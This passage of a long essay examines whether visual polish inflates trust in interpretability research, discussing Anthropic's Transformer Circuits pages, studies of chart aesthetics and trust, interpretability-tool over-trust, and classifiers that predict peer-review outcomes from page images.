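Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the experiment behind the plot on four open models, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. The results again had a single sharp peak, but it was at the last token of the prompt in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. Both positions are right before the rhyme, where the model could just be choosing its next word. Changes at the line break did not affect the rhyme. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the last token,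 though it was much weaker. The peak's position therefore matters more than its shape, and a sharp peak is not enough to show planning.

Jacopin's models were far smaller than Haiku, and the method for finding features favored those that directly promote a word, so it could have missed features that represent a plan. In a further test without transcoders, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interpreted the results as limiting how far Anthropic's finding generalizes, not as refuting it.

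These studies are compatible with what Lindsey and colleagues claimed, since they described their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in particular cases. The rabbit example does not show how language models in general write poems. The finding about Haiku itself still rests on Anthropic's account.

### Praise for the pages and trust in the site

The software developer Simon Willison was delighted to find web pages instead of PDFs, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post from the day the articles appeared. This praises the format's convenience but doesn't show that it made the findings more believable. Emmanuel Ameisen, a lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, has cited "beautiful papers" as part of the reason for entering the field. "Beautiful" could refer to the ideas as much as to the pages, but if it refers to the pages and others had the same experience,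 polish may influence which topics researchers take up, whether or not it affects what they believe.

A rating on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, is more direct evidence that the site's name lends credibility. The wiki rates the Haiku article 4 out of 5 for quality and lists the rating as inherited from the article's venue, Transformer Circuits. Its description of the rating refers to an established institution with editorial oversight. A thorough article and a rough one on the same site would inherit the same rating.

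### Lab-meeting notes under the same banner

The Transformer Circuits site also deliberately publishes rough work in its "Circuits Updates". In the May 2026 issue, Anthropic explains that some of the notes are early versions of research it expects to publish, while others are minor points that will probably never become papers. It asks readers to treat the notes like remarks at a lab meeting, and makes the same request in the July, August and November 2025 issues and the June 2026 issue.

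The request is clear and comes before the first note, but the rest of the page is more formal. It has the Transformer Circuits banner and a layout similar to that of the full articles, and each note names its authors and an editor. Some of the subjects, such as how a persona changes a chatbot's answers and which features will steer a model's behavior, don't sound minor either. Someone who sees only a screenshot of one figure, or who arrives in the middle of the page, can easily miss the request.

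People do not always repeat the caveat when they cite the notes. One Longterm Wiki reference list includes the July 2025 issue next to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a full research article, and only the title "Circuits Updates" marks the difference. This is a single example, and reference lists rarely have room for caveats, but it shows how easily the warning is omitted. A visibly plainer design for the notes would help, because the warning would then still be visible in screenshots.

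Anthropic should keep publishing its informal notes because they let outsiders learn about problems early. A requirement to polish each one would delay them or keep them private. Distill's editors had the same worry when they started the Circuits thread.

### The priorities update of December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would focus less on explaining neural networks completely and more on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It was making better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, an approach related to the natural language autoencoders that the site had covered earlier in the year. Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools in production, although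 the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Careful readers of the 2025 articles had reason to expect this difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues had written that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, and that a mechanism almost always involved more than they had described. Readers who mainly remembered the diagrams, in which a few labeled boxes lead from Dallas to Austin, may have been more surprised.

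## Experiments on whether attractive graphics raise trust

Experiments can measure how much polish adds to readers' trust by keeping the data the same and changing only how a graphic looks. Researchers have run such experiments with charts, maps and displays that explain a model's decisions, mostly on members of the public. Comparing articles from Distill and Anthropic with plainer papers cannot isolate this effect, because the articles also had well-known authors and reported different research.

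### Beautiful graphs from science, news and social media

The most direct test is *Fooled by Beautiful Data* (2022), by the psychologists Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton. Their first three studies used 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news outlets and 439 from social media. Participants rated how beautiful each graph looked and how much they trusted it. They put more trust in the more beautiful graphs in all three collections, according to *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, a Notes on Persuasion newsletter article that quotes the paper at length. The effects were large and held for topics from sports to specialized science.

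These ratings alone don't show that beauty causes trust, since people who are careful with data may also draw better graphs. So in a fourth study, Lin and Thornton presented the same data in more and less beautiful ways, and people trusted the more beautiful versions more. They also gave some graphs misleading axes. For example, if an axis starts at 90, a bar for 94 looks twice as tall as a bar for 92. The misleading axes had no detectable effect on trust.

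Participants may simply have noticed the beauty and missed the flaw, rather than caring more about beauty than accuracy. Readers of interpretability research are often in the same position, because a figure can look good even when a baseline is missing. More education did not protect people from the effect of beauty. However, Lin and Thornton did not target visualization experts, so this result provides little evidence about people trained to judge graphs.

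Color mattered most to perceived beauty. People found graphs with vibrant colors the most beautiful and graphs in black, white and red the least. Anyone can change a palette in a few minutes, so color is a poor signal of credibility.

Lin and Thornton also looked at why beauty raised trust. A more beautiful graph made people think its maker was more competent, and people who thought so trusted the graph more. Once the researchers accounted for these judgments, beauty had no significant remaining effect on trust.

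This fits the idea that readers treat a graph's polish as a signal about the person who made it. But it doesn't rule out the halo effect, which could also make someone seem competent because their graph is pretty. Telling some participants that a computer program chose the colors could help separate the two explanations, since only a halo effect should remain once they know this.

Outside the experiment, papers with more beautiful graphs also had more citations, and more beautiful graphs on Reddit received more comments. Lin and Thornton found no such link for news graphs, but they had to estimate those graphs' impact from social-media activity tracked by an outside app. The citation result is hard to interpret because a well-funded lab may both employ a designer and produce more important findings, and some of the Reddit comments may have been complaints.

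### Two earlier claims that did not hold up

Two well-known claims about persuasive pictures give reason for caution. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab reported that adding a trivial graph to a promotion for a made-up drug made people more likely to believe in the drug. Tal said "Graphs equal truthiness" in Elizabeth Preston's article *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (2014). The Jury Expert's *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015) cited the lab's research as evidence that graphs, formulas and brain scans could make courtroom testimony more convincing.

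Other researchers later failed to replicate the study, according to a March 2018 update to Preston's article. That September, Wansink resigned from Cornell after a faculty committee found misreported data and problematic statistics in his work, according to an article quoted in *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that readers rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the text came with a brain image, but later attempts to replicate this also failed.

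Both of these studies tested whether adding a scientific-looking picture persuades people. Lin and Thornton instead compared more and less attractive graphs, so the failed replications don't contradict them. Their evidence is also broader, since beauty and trust were correlated across 859 graphs from three kinds of source. But the claim that beauty causes trust depends mainly on one experiment, and the idea that pretty pictures fool people is appealing enough to spread long before anyone repeats the research.

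### Decoration can lower credibility

Not every kind of visual effort makes people trust a graphic more. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected eight decorated bar charts. Four had hand-drawn lines and lettering in the style of the data journalist Mona Chalabi, and four used pictures of real objects as bars. The researchers then drew a plain version of each with the same data and layout, and asked 148 people in the United States to rate the credibility of the charts' messages from 1 to 7.

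Plain charts averaged 5.04, image-style charts 4.88 and cartoon-style charts 3.76. When participants had to choose the more credible of two charts, they strongly preferred plain charts to cartoon ones but showed no significant preference between plain and image-style charts. They gave similar answers when asked which chart they would use in a professional presentation.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues had 160 people rank six versions of the same chart for each of four topics. This let the researchers compare pairs of versions that differed in only one element.

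| Change to the chart | Effect on its credibility rank among six |
|---|---|
| Color instead of grayscale | About one place higher |
| Hand-drawn font instead of a common one | About 2.75 places lower |
| Cartoon bars instead of plain ones | About one place lower |
| Image bars instead of plain ones | Lower on three of the four topics |

The researchers had expected color to reduce credibility because participants in the first experiment had described neutral colors as more objective. Evidently, people's stated reasons don't always match their choices. The color result is consistent with Lin and Thornton's, while the font result shows that a single detail can lower credibility more than color raises it.

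Some participants reasoned like Spence's employers. One thought an image-style chart looked more professional because "someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing", and another trusted a chart more because its maker seemed to have put more effort into it. But most people rated the cartoon chart lower, although a good one also takes skill and time, so effort seems to help only when the result looks like something a serious source would publish.

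Song and colleagues suggest that, after decades of the same software defaults, people associate standard fonts, muted colors and gridlines with scientific detachment. If this is right, the default look of plain charts is itself a credibility signal, and it requires no extra design work. The ordinary conference PDF may benefit from the same association among researchers. However, 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts as the least credible.

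Visualization literacy, measured with a short test of chart reading, made no significant difference to credibility in either experiment. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier study of journalism in which interactive charts made people more engaged but did not significantly change how credible they found the content.

### When a chart looks too good

Viewers also guess who made a chart and why. MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data* describes research by former Distill editor Arvind Satyanarayan, anthropologist Graham Jones and their colleagues. The project grew out of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the researchers noticed that some amateur scientists were using official data to make their own charts challenging mainstream findings. A chart's professional look was therefore not a reliable sign of its source.

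In the team's surveys, some people saw a very attractive chart as a warning sign. Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data* quotes one respondent who thought that a very pretty chart must have come from a designer working with a marketing department, and was therefore meant to sell something. Charts that seemed to use a word processor's default settings came across as amateurish but honest.

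The same article reports that viewers' impressions of the maker's intentions explained 38% of the variation in trust, and beauty explained 13%. If each figure describes one factor on its own, these correspond to correlations of about 0.62 and 0.36.

Polish may raise trust in Anthropic's articles among readers who see them as a gift to the field, and lower it among those who see them as advertising. These effects could nearly cancel out in an average, even if both were strong. Lin and Thornton's large average effect suggests that suspicion is the less common reaction, but their participants weren't reading a company's research about its own products.

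### Plots that show the individual data points

The most encouraging result is for the sina plot, which shows readers more of the evidence than a bar chart of averages does. A bar chart of averages hides how individual results vary. Two groups with averages of 50 and 60 produce the same pair of bars whether everyone scored within two points of their group's average or the scores ran from 0 to 100. A sina plot draws a dot for every observation and spreads the dots sideways where many have similar values, so readers can tell these two cases apart.

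In a preregistered study, *Insufficient Information To Assess Trustworthiness*, 162 people saw the same textbook result as a bar chart and as a sina plot, in random order, and rated how trustworthy each graph was from 0 to 100. The sina plot scored higher (*d* = 0.66). Seventy percent of participants trusted the sina plot more, while 17% favored the bar chart.

The difference was still a moderate 0.45 standard deviations when the researchers compared only the first graph each person saw. It therefore didn't depend on seeing both graphs, which could have drawn attention to what the bar chart left out. If ratings were normally distributed, a random person who saw the sina plot first would give a higher rating than one who saw the bar chart first about 62% of the time.

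The sina plot was visually denser than the bar chart, so readers did not simply trust the simplest graphic most. For interpretability, this means that authors don't always have to choose between being persuasive and being open. Many plotting programs can draw a scatter of every result with one line of code, and the scatter makes a fluke or a few extreme values easier to spot. Cunningham and colleagues were similarly open when they printed a table of their first five features, including one with a negative score.

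Participants often criticized the bar chart for giving too little information to judge. They more often trusted the sina plot by default, which is less reassuring because some may have liked seeing data without using it to check anything. The study used a single result and did not compare good data with bad, so participants might have trusted a sina plot of made-up numbers just as much.

*The impact of data reliability and semantic color congruence* (2026) tested maps with and without a pattern of dots marking how reliable the data was, and with colors that did or did not match the map's subject. Neither change had much effect on trust in two crowdsourced studies. People may have overlooked the dots or not known how to use them.

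### Accurate panels that hid an unfair model

Showing more information can also mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unfair model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, but a rule that passed everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

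All participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was all correct, but none of it would help a reader work out what the model was doing. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

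People who saw all the panels agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group without extra panels. In the group without extra panels, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody in any group gave a fully correct description of how the model worked.

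With only 27 or 28 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so the significant differences it found may be overestimates. Several of the fairness ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Correll and colleagues also varied the amount of information and left the effect of attractive design to future research.

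Even so, their study resembles a problem in interpretability publishing, where an article can surround its main claim with true but irrelevant material, such as a histogram of activations or the number of features in the autoencoder. The sina plot and the extra panels both showed people more data and raised their trust. Some of the added trust in the sina plot was justified because its dots were the evidence for the result, but the extra panels gave no good reason for more trust because they left out the one piece of information that mattered. An author can't conclude that added information was useful just because it increased readers' trust.

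### When understanding lowers trust

A good display should make people trust a bad model less, and sometimes it does. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, a model that recommended whether to approve loans. The model favored men. In one pair of examples, it gave different recommendations for a man and a woman with the same age, education, occupation and working hours.

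The researchers explained the same model with six existing displays and gave each participant one of them. Some displays printed how much each fact about the applicant had pushed the decision up or down. With the others, participants had to work this out, for instance from curves showing how the recommendation would change with age. Participants understood the model much better with the explicit displays, averaging 39.0 for comprehension, against 23.5 with the others.

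They also trusted it less. Across participants, comprehension and trust had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.28). People who understood the model better noticed more bias, and those who noticed more bias trusted it less. After the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension no longer predicted trust.

Kaufman and colleagues then ran experiments that changed one thing at a time. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the display to make the unfair model look less biased, without changing the model itself, raised trust by 0.19, less than half as much. People still understood the model's decisions well with the redesigned display.

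It is better to judge an interpretability figure by whether its template makes well-supported explanations look convincing and poorly supported ones look doubtful than by whether readers like or trust it. A template that makes both look convincing doesn't help readers, however much data it contains. Researchers could test this with little effort by also drawing their figures for a random model, much as Bricken and colleagues did when they published features from a model with shuffled weights.

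Participants' sense of how well they understood the model correlated at only 0.33 with their actual comprehension. Asking readers whether a figure helped them understand is therefore a weak test of whether it did.

### Data scientists and interpretability tools

The closest research to this field has studied people who build machine-learning models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how data scientists used two popular tools that mostly chart how a model's inputs, such as age or education, affect its predictions. These tools don't reveal a network's internal parts, but their users similarly have to decide from a picture whether an account of a model makes sense.

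Eleven data scientists worked with a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had planted problems in its data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. A chart of age against predicted income showed the spike, but only 4 of the 11 identified the problem. Only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. The group did better with broader questions, and 10 of the 11 recognized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

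Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial, and many leaned toward deploying the model despite noticing something suspicious. Some saw manipulated explanations that made no sense and still tended to accept the model, though more experienced data scientists did so less.

Participants trusted the tools too much partly because the tools had charts and were publicly available. Both facts signal credibility but have nothing to do with whether a particular chart is right. Participants presumably assumed that somebody else had checked a widely used tool, and readers of the Transformer Circuits site could assume the same about a familiar kind of figure.

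The 2020 study had no group without the charts, so it can't show how much better or worse people would have done without them. In a later, preregistered experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners, including researchers, to analyze a data set and answer questions about it and the model. One group worked without interpretability tools, two had static charts, and two had interactive dashboards that let them change inputs and compare cases.

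People with static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without any tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. They seem to have stopped once they had an answer that looked good enough. In an example from the paper, a chart might suggest that the model would have predicted death for a first-class passenger on the *Titanic* if that passenger had been 70 instead of 37. This is plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it is wrong for this passenger because of the first-class ticket.

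Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. Participants reported more mental effort with these tools and found them less usable, but still settled for inaccurate answers. This is a problem for the theory behind Distill, whose editors hoped that readers who could change a model would test it. A dashboard lets people check a claim but doesn't give them a reason to. An interactive article has an advantage over a dashboard because its author can direct readers to the one setting that matters, but the author may also direct them away from it.

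Prior experience did not protect people in this experiment. Those who answered accurately tended to be more skeptical and less confident, and to find their tools less usable. These exploratory results don't prove that a smooth experience causes mistakes, because people who looked more closely may have been more likely to run into a tool's problems. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a figure readers find easy and reassuring is the one that serves them best.

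Neither study varied how attractive the charts were, so the over-trust might have been just as great with ugly ones. The same uncertainty applies to prose. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that language models write from the output of such tools. These explanations often score well for plausibility and coherence, but the study concluded that they give readers a shortcut to trust without helping them make decisions. Fluent text seems to pose much the same risk of over-trust as a good chart.

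### What experts accept

Experts appear more cautious than novices, at least when asked to be. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools mainly out of curiosity, while experts wanted to work efficiently and were wary of the tools' output. This fits the 2020 finding about experienced data scientists better than the 2024 finding. Experts may be more careful in work they know well than in an unfamiliar exercise.

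*May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 visualization specialists and scientists about changes that make a scientific image more attractive. Respondents found it much more acceptable to adjust the lighting or camera position than to add a feature or change a shape. They rated smoothing the data among the most acceptable changes and blurring the view much less acceptable, although only smoothing alters the data. They judged changes by whether they would affect the interpretation.

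When the experts rated the same changes again, supposing that an AI system had made them, they rated every type lower. They commented that they had assumed a person would have intentions, accountability and knowledge of the subject. The images were identical, so the difference came from beliefs about the maker. This is easier to explain if people treat polish as a signal of the author's competence than if polish simply creates a halo effect.

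The surveyed experts were strictest about research papers, where AI-enhanced images averaged 0.96 for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.21 in social-media posts. But the survey measured approval, and people can disapprove of beautified figures in general while still trusting a particular one that looks good. Experts also can't discount an AI tool's contribution unless someone tells them about it.

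### No test on interpretability researchers

No published experiment appears to have compared how much interpretability researchers trust the same finding in polished and plain versions. The tests of feature visualizations included a few specialists but measured how well the images worked rather than trust. The 2024 experiment included machine-learning researchers but gave them data-analysis tools instead of research articles.

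Education, chart-reading skill and experience with machine learning each failed to protect people from this effect in at least one study. Specialists could still be less susceptible than the public because they know which controls to look for. Interpretability researchers also know which groups publish in which style, so they may infer more from a familiar layout than a stranger would. Polish probably has some effect on these researchers. The effect is probably smaller than it is on the public when the researchers read closely, and perhaps similar when they skim.

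A useful experiment would vary the evidence along with the presentation. Suppose that readers rate their trust from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 60 |
| Polished | 55 | 65 |

Polish adds 15 points to the weak article but only 5 to the strong one. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10, so readers find it harder to tell weak evidence from strong. If polish instead added 5 points to the weak article and 15 to the strong one, the average rise in trust would be the same, but the gap would grow to 30 and readers would judge the evidence better. An experiment that used only sound articles could not show whether polish narrows or widens the gap.

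Finding enough readers would be difficult. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 80 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, the size of the sina plot's advantage on first viewing. It needs more than 400 in each to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.19, the gain from the cosmetic redesign of the loan display. Measuring whether polish changes the gap between weak and strong evidence would usually take even more people. Asking each researcher to judge several short articles would reduce the number required.

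The articles would also have to report unpublished results, since specialists would recognize famous ones. Every version should carry the same byline or none. Even then, a page that looks like Transformer Circuits may make readers think of Anthropic, so the researchers could include a polished design that doesn't resemble any well-known site to separate the effect of polish from that association.

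## Predicting peer-review decisions from how a paper looks

Machine-learning conferences produce a large record of expert judgments that researchers can compare with how the papers look. ICLR alone reviewed more than 19,000 papers for 2026. It also publishes its reviews and decisions, even for rejected papers (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*). If a computer can predict these decisions from page images, appearance must at least be correlated with expert approval.

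### Huang's classifier of page images

In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) trained an image classifier to tell good computer-vision papers from bad ones using only their overall visual appearance. Huang shrank eight pages of each paper into one small picture with about 6,300 pixels per page, too few for anyone to read the text. After training on papers from 2013 to 2017, the classifier correctly judged about 92% of papers from CVPR 2018, a leading computer-vision conference.

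CVPR did not release its rejected papers, so Huang used papers from its workshops as the bad examples. Some of these had also been accepted at a main conference, and others had never been submitted to one, so the classifier may have learned what workshop papers look like rather than what rejected papers look like. The test set had 978 conference papers and 247 workshop papers, so a program that always guessed "conference" would have been right 80% of the time.

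Huang knew that the classifier could use such cues. It reached 100% accuracy with the page headers left on, so Huang removed them and excluded papers shorter than seven pages. But the papers were published versions with authors' names, and other differences between conferences and workshops may have remained. Heatmaps of what counted against a paper highlighted half-empty last pages and first pages without an illustration. Huang pointed out that well-polished papers often fill exactly eight pages because their authors squeeze the text to fit. Different page limits at some workshops could also explain the empty space.

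The project was partly a joke. Huang ran the classifier on *Deep Paper Gestalt* itself, and it rejected the paper with 97.4% confidence. Huang doubted that any conference would ever use the classifier, warned that it could reject good research that was badly laid out, and suggested ICLR's public rejections as a better source of data.

### PaperScorer's accepted and rejected papers

In October 2026, three Princeton researchers published a much more careful test, *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026). They collected 24,888 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also built a balanced set of 83,656 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Because arXiv does not record rejections, they treated a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings.

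They removed authors' names, affiliations, acknowledgments, code links and reference lists. They also left out ICLR 2024, for which only the final versions of accepted papers were public. Even with the names in those papers masked, the image model did suspiciously well, apparently because the author block had shifted the rest of the page.

Konan and colleagues then trained models to answer "accept" or "reject". The text model received the extracted text, including formulas and tables but not figures. The image model received a screenshot of every page. For comparison, they fitted a simple statistical model to countable features, and the paper's length was the best predictor among them.

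| What the model received | Accuracy on ICLR | Accuracy on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Countable features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Extracted text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

No model could get close to 100% accuracy, because peer review involves a lot of luck. If a paper has a 70% chance of acceptance, even a perfect predictor will be wrong about it 30% of the time. In experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, a second committee would have rejected about half the papers that the first accepted. From these experiments, Konan and colleagues roughly estimated the best possible accuracy on a balanced set at 80%. Reviewers' ratings do better, predicting ICLR decisions with about 91% accuracy in *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), but they already reflect the luck of who reviewed the paper.

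The image model was most accurate for papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, and close to chance for those in the middle. Its "accept" predictions were also less reliable at ICLR's actual acceptance rate of about 31%, where 47% of them were correct.

### Why images did better than text

Images had a small but statistically significant advantage over text on both data sets, of 2.3 points on ICLR and 3.3 on arXiv. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do significantly better with images than with text.

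Some of the image model's advantage may come from evidence in the figures, which the text model was not given, rather than from visual polish. A plot showing that a method fails on half its tests is informative regardless of how it looks.

The images may also have contained traces of the review process. ICLR authors can revise their papers during review, and some mark the changes in colored text, which is visible in a screenshot but not in plain extracted text. Authors with a good chance of acceptance probably have more reason to revise. In Kargaran and colleagues' data for 2025, authors took part in the discussion of 96% of the reviews whose ratings rose, compared with 66% of those whose ratings stayed the same. Colored text could therefore help a model predict acceptance even if reviewers didn't care how the paper looked.

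Some of the accepted papers on arXiv are versions uploaded after review. Their authors may have improved them in response to reviewers' comments, so some of the difference in appearance could be a result of the review rather than a cause of the decision.

### Ten pages in one image

Konan and colleagues also tested how well a model did when much of the text was too small to read. They shrank ten pages into a single image, from which the untrained version of their image model transcribed about 30% of the text, compared with about 80% from separate screenshots. A model trained on the combined images was still right 66.1% of the time on ICLR, 2.2 points less than with full-size pages and about the same as the model that read the full text. They did not repeat the test on arXiv.

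They conjecture that the image model relies on paper gestalt, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of appearance from the effect of the still-readable text. This is a serious limitation, because reading 30% of a paper may be enough to tell what it is about and how ambitious it is. The readable part may well include the title and section headings, which are usually in larger type.

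Even a small image shows roughly how long a paper is and how many figures it has. Countable features alone gave 61.1% accuracy, 11 points better than guessing, while the combined images did 16 points better than guessing. Much of what the model learned from the small images could therefore be fairly crude.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a text model only the words that are readable in the combined image, or by shrinking the pages until no words are readable. Konan and colleagues used real rejections, but their combined images had about 360,000 pixels per page, nearly 60 times as many as Huang's, and left some of the text readable. Huang made the text unreadable but had no real rejections. A study that used ICLR's rejected papers and images as small as Huang's would test gestalt better than either did.

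### Tables, figures and equations

Reviewers might also respond to particular visual elements. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. For the years with suitable ratings, they counted each paper's tables, figures and equations, up to ten of each, and correlated the counts with reviewers' ratings.

| Number of | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty | Contribution |
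|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Figures | −0.06 | 0.08 | Not significant |
| Equations | Not significant | Not significant | 0.05 |

Papers with more tables and equations had slightly higher ratings for contribution. Those with many tables or figures had slightly lower ratings for technical novelty but higher ones for empirical novelty. These relationships are all tiny. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, and it is statistically significant here because there were thousands of papers.

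The pattern could appear even if reviewers don't care about appearance. A paper with many tables is often a large experimental study, which reviewers could reasonably consider strong on new results and weaker on new methods. The counts also don't measure the quality of the figures' design, and the ratings are not acceptance decisions.

Jung and colleagues found a larger difference for supplementary material, code and data. Papers with any of these had an acceptance rate of 44.0%, compared with 32.5% for the rest. Readable prose stopped being an advantage after the release of ChatGPT. Jung and colleagues advised conference organizers that "substance must take priority over polish".

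### Acceptance is not truth

Some connection between presentation and acceptance is built into ICLR's rules, which have reviewers score a paper's presentation separately from its soundness and contribution. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) found that the contribution score was by far the best predictor of the overall rating in 2026, but presentation also mattered. A model that predicts acceptance is therefore partly predicting whether reviewers liked the presentation.

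Reviewers also combine these scores differently. Kitch and Shah estimated, using a simplified model of the process, that nearly 16% of decisions would change if everyone combined them the same way. Reviewers don't agree closely on the same paper either. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.49 between ICLR reviewers' ratings even at the highest confidence level, which just 10% of reviewers reported.

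None of these studies checked whether the accepted papers' claims were correct. In PaperScorer's simple model, papers that referred to figures more often were more likely to be accepted. But the number of figures did not help predict which papers Raff could reproduce. The two studies measured figures differently, but they suggest that a feature that helps predict acceptance may not help predict whether a result can be reproduced.

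For 678 papers from ICLR 2025, Konan and colleagues found that PaperScorer's estimates and the reviewers' ratings each had a correlation of about 0.25 with later citations. This is some evidence that the estimates reflect more than the reviewers' whims. But researchers also cite papers that turn out to be wrong, and polish may itself attract citations.

### Appearance as a stand-in for care

A model can predict decisions from appearance even if appearance doesn't influence reviewers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful authors write 50 of 100 papers and careless authors write the other 50. Reviewers read only plain text and accept 35 of the careful papers and 15 of the careless ones. Careful authors produce neat pages 80% of the time, and careless authors 20%.

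If neatness is otherwise unrelated to acceptance, a program that predicts "accept" for every neat paper and "reject" for the rest will correctly identify 31 of the 50 accepted papers and 31 of the 50 rejected ones, or 62% overall, even though no reviewer saw a page. This works because neatness is correlated with care, which affected what the reviewers read.

More worryingly, Konan and colleagues suggest that if overall presentation determines much of the decision, reviewers may react to a paper first and then write a review that justifies the reaction. They cite psychological research in which people rationalize snap judgments. This may happen, but their results would look much the same if reviewers reached their decisions by studying the experiments closely.

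One experiment changed presentation directly. An AI agent rewrote sections of 30 accepted papers that had low presentation scores and that PaperScorer rated as borderline. It could change the framing, structure and notation but not the numerical results. The edits could raise the text model's estimated chance of acceptance, but the estimate leveled off below 70%. This shows that presentation affects the model's estimate, but it doesn't show that presentation affects reviewers. The edits also changed the writing rather than the look of the page.

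To measure how a paper's design affects reviewers, researchers would have to give them the same paper in different designs, as others have done with graphs and members of the public. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (2026) examined 374 decorated papers from conferences on visualization and human–computer interaction, found that decoration was becoming more common, and called for experiments on how it affects readers.

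### Web articles that no one can reject

Konan and colleagues give interpretability as an example of research without a benchmark, where an automated estimate of peer reviewers' opinion could be attractive. They also propose using PaperScorer to reorder the results of literature searches. On 148 difficult searches, this helped bring the papers people were looking for into the top ten. But if the model gives polished papers higher scores, a sound but plain paper could become harder to find as well as harder to publish.

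The model would be a poor way to judge articles on the Transformer Circuits site. These articles don't go through a conference's accept-or-reject process, so there are no rejected ones to train on. The predictions of a model trained on conference papers might simply reflect the unfamiliar format. When Konan and colleagues tested their ICLR-trained image model on the arXiv papers, it classified only half of the accepted ones as accepted.

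Polish could also matter more on the web than at conferences. A conference template fixes the fonts, margins and columns, which limits how much papers can differ in appearance, whereas web authors can design everything. Conference reviewers also have to score soundness separately, as Distill's reviewers did, while readers of a web article can be impressed by it without considering whether it is sound.

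## The cost of polish for independent researchers, before and after AI tools

Authors' resources limit how good a web article can look. Until recently, this favored groups with experienced designers and programmers on staff. A researcher working alone had to learn design and programming or publish something plain.

### Who made Anthropic's figures

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) credits nine of its 25 authors with work on the feature browser, the plots or the diagrams.

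| Work | Authors credited |
|---|---|
| Early version of the browser | Bricken |
| Published browser | Chen, with support from Carter |
| Tools for collecting the data to display | Bricken, Templeton, Conerly |
| New kinds of plot for studying single features | Olah, Batson, Henighan |
| Maps of related features | Carter |
| Diagrams | Olah, Batson, Jermyn, Carter |

All nine did work other than design. Chen also ran experiments that convinced the team a rival approach was less promising, and Carter managed the team. The researchers first used many of the plots to study the features, so nobody could say exactly how much of the effort went into polish. Other colleagues at Anthropic helped explore the features at a "Feature Party", which a researcher without colleagues can't easily organize.

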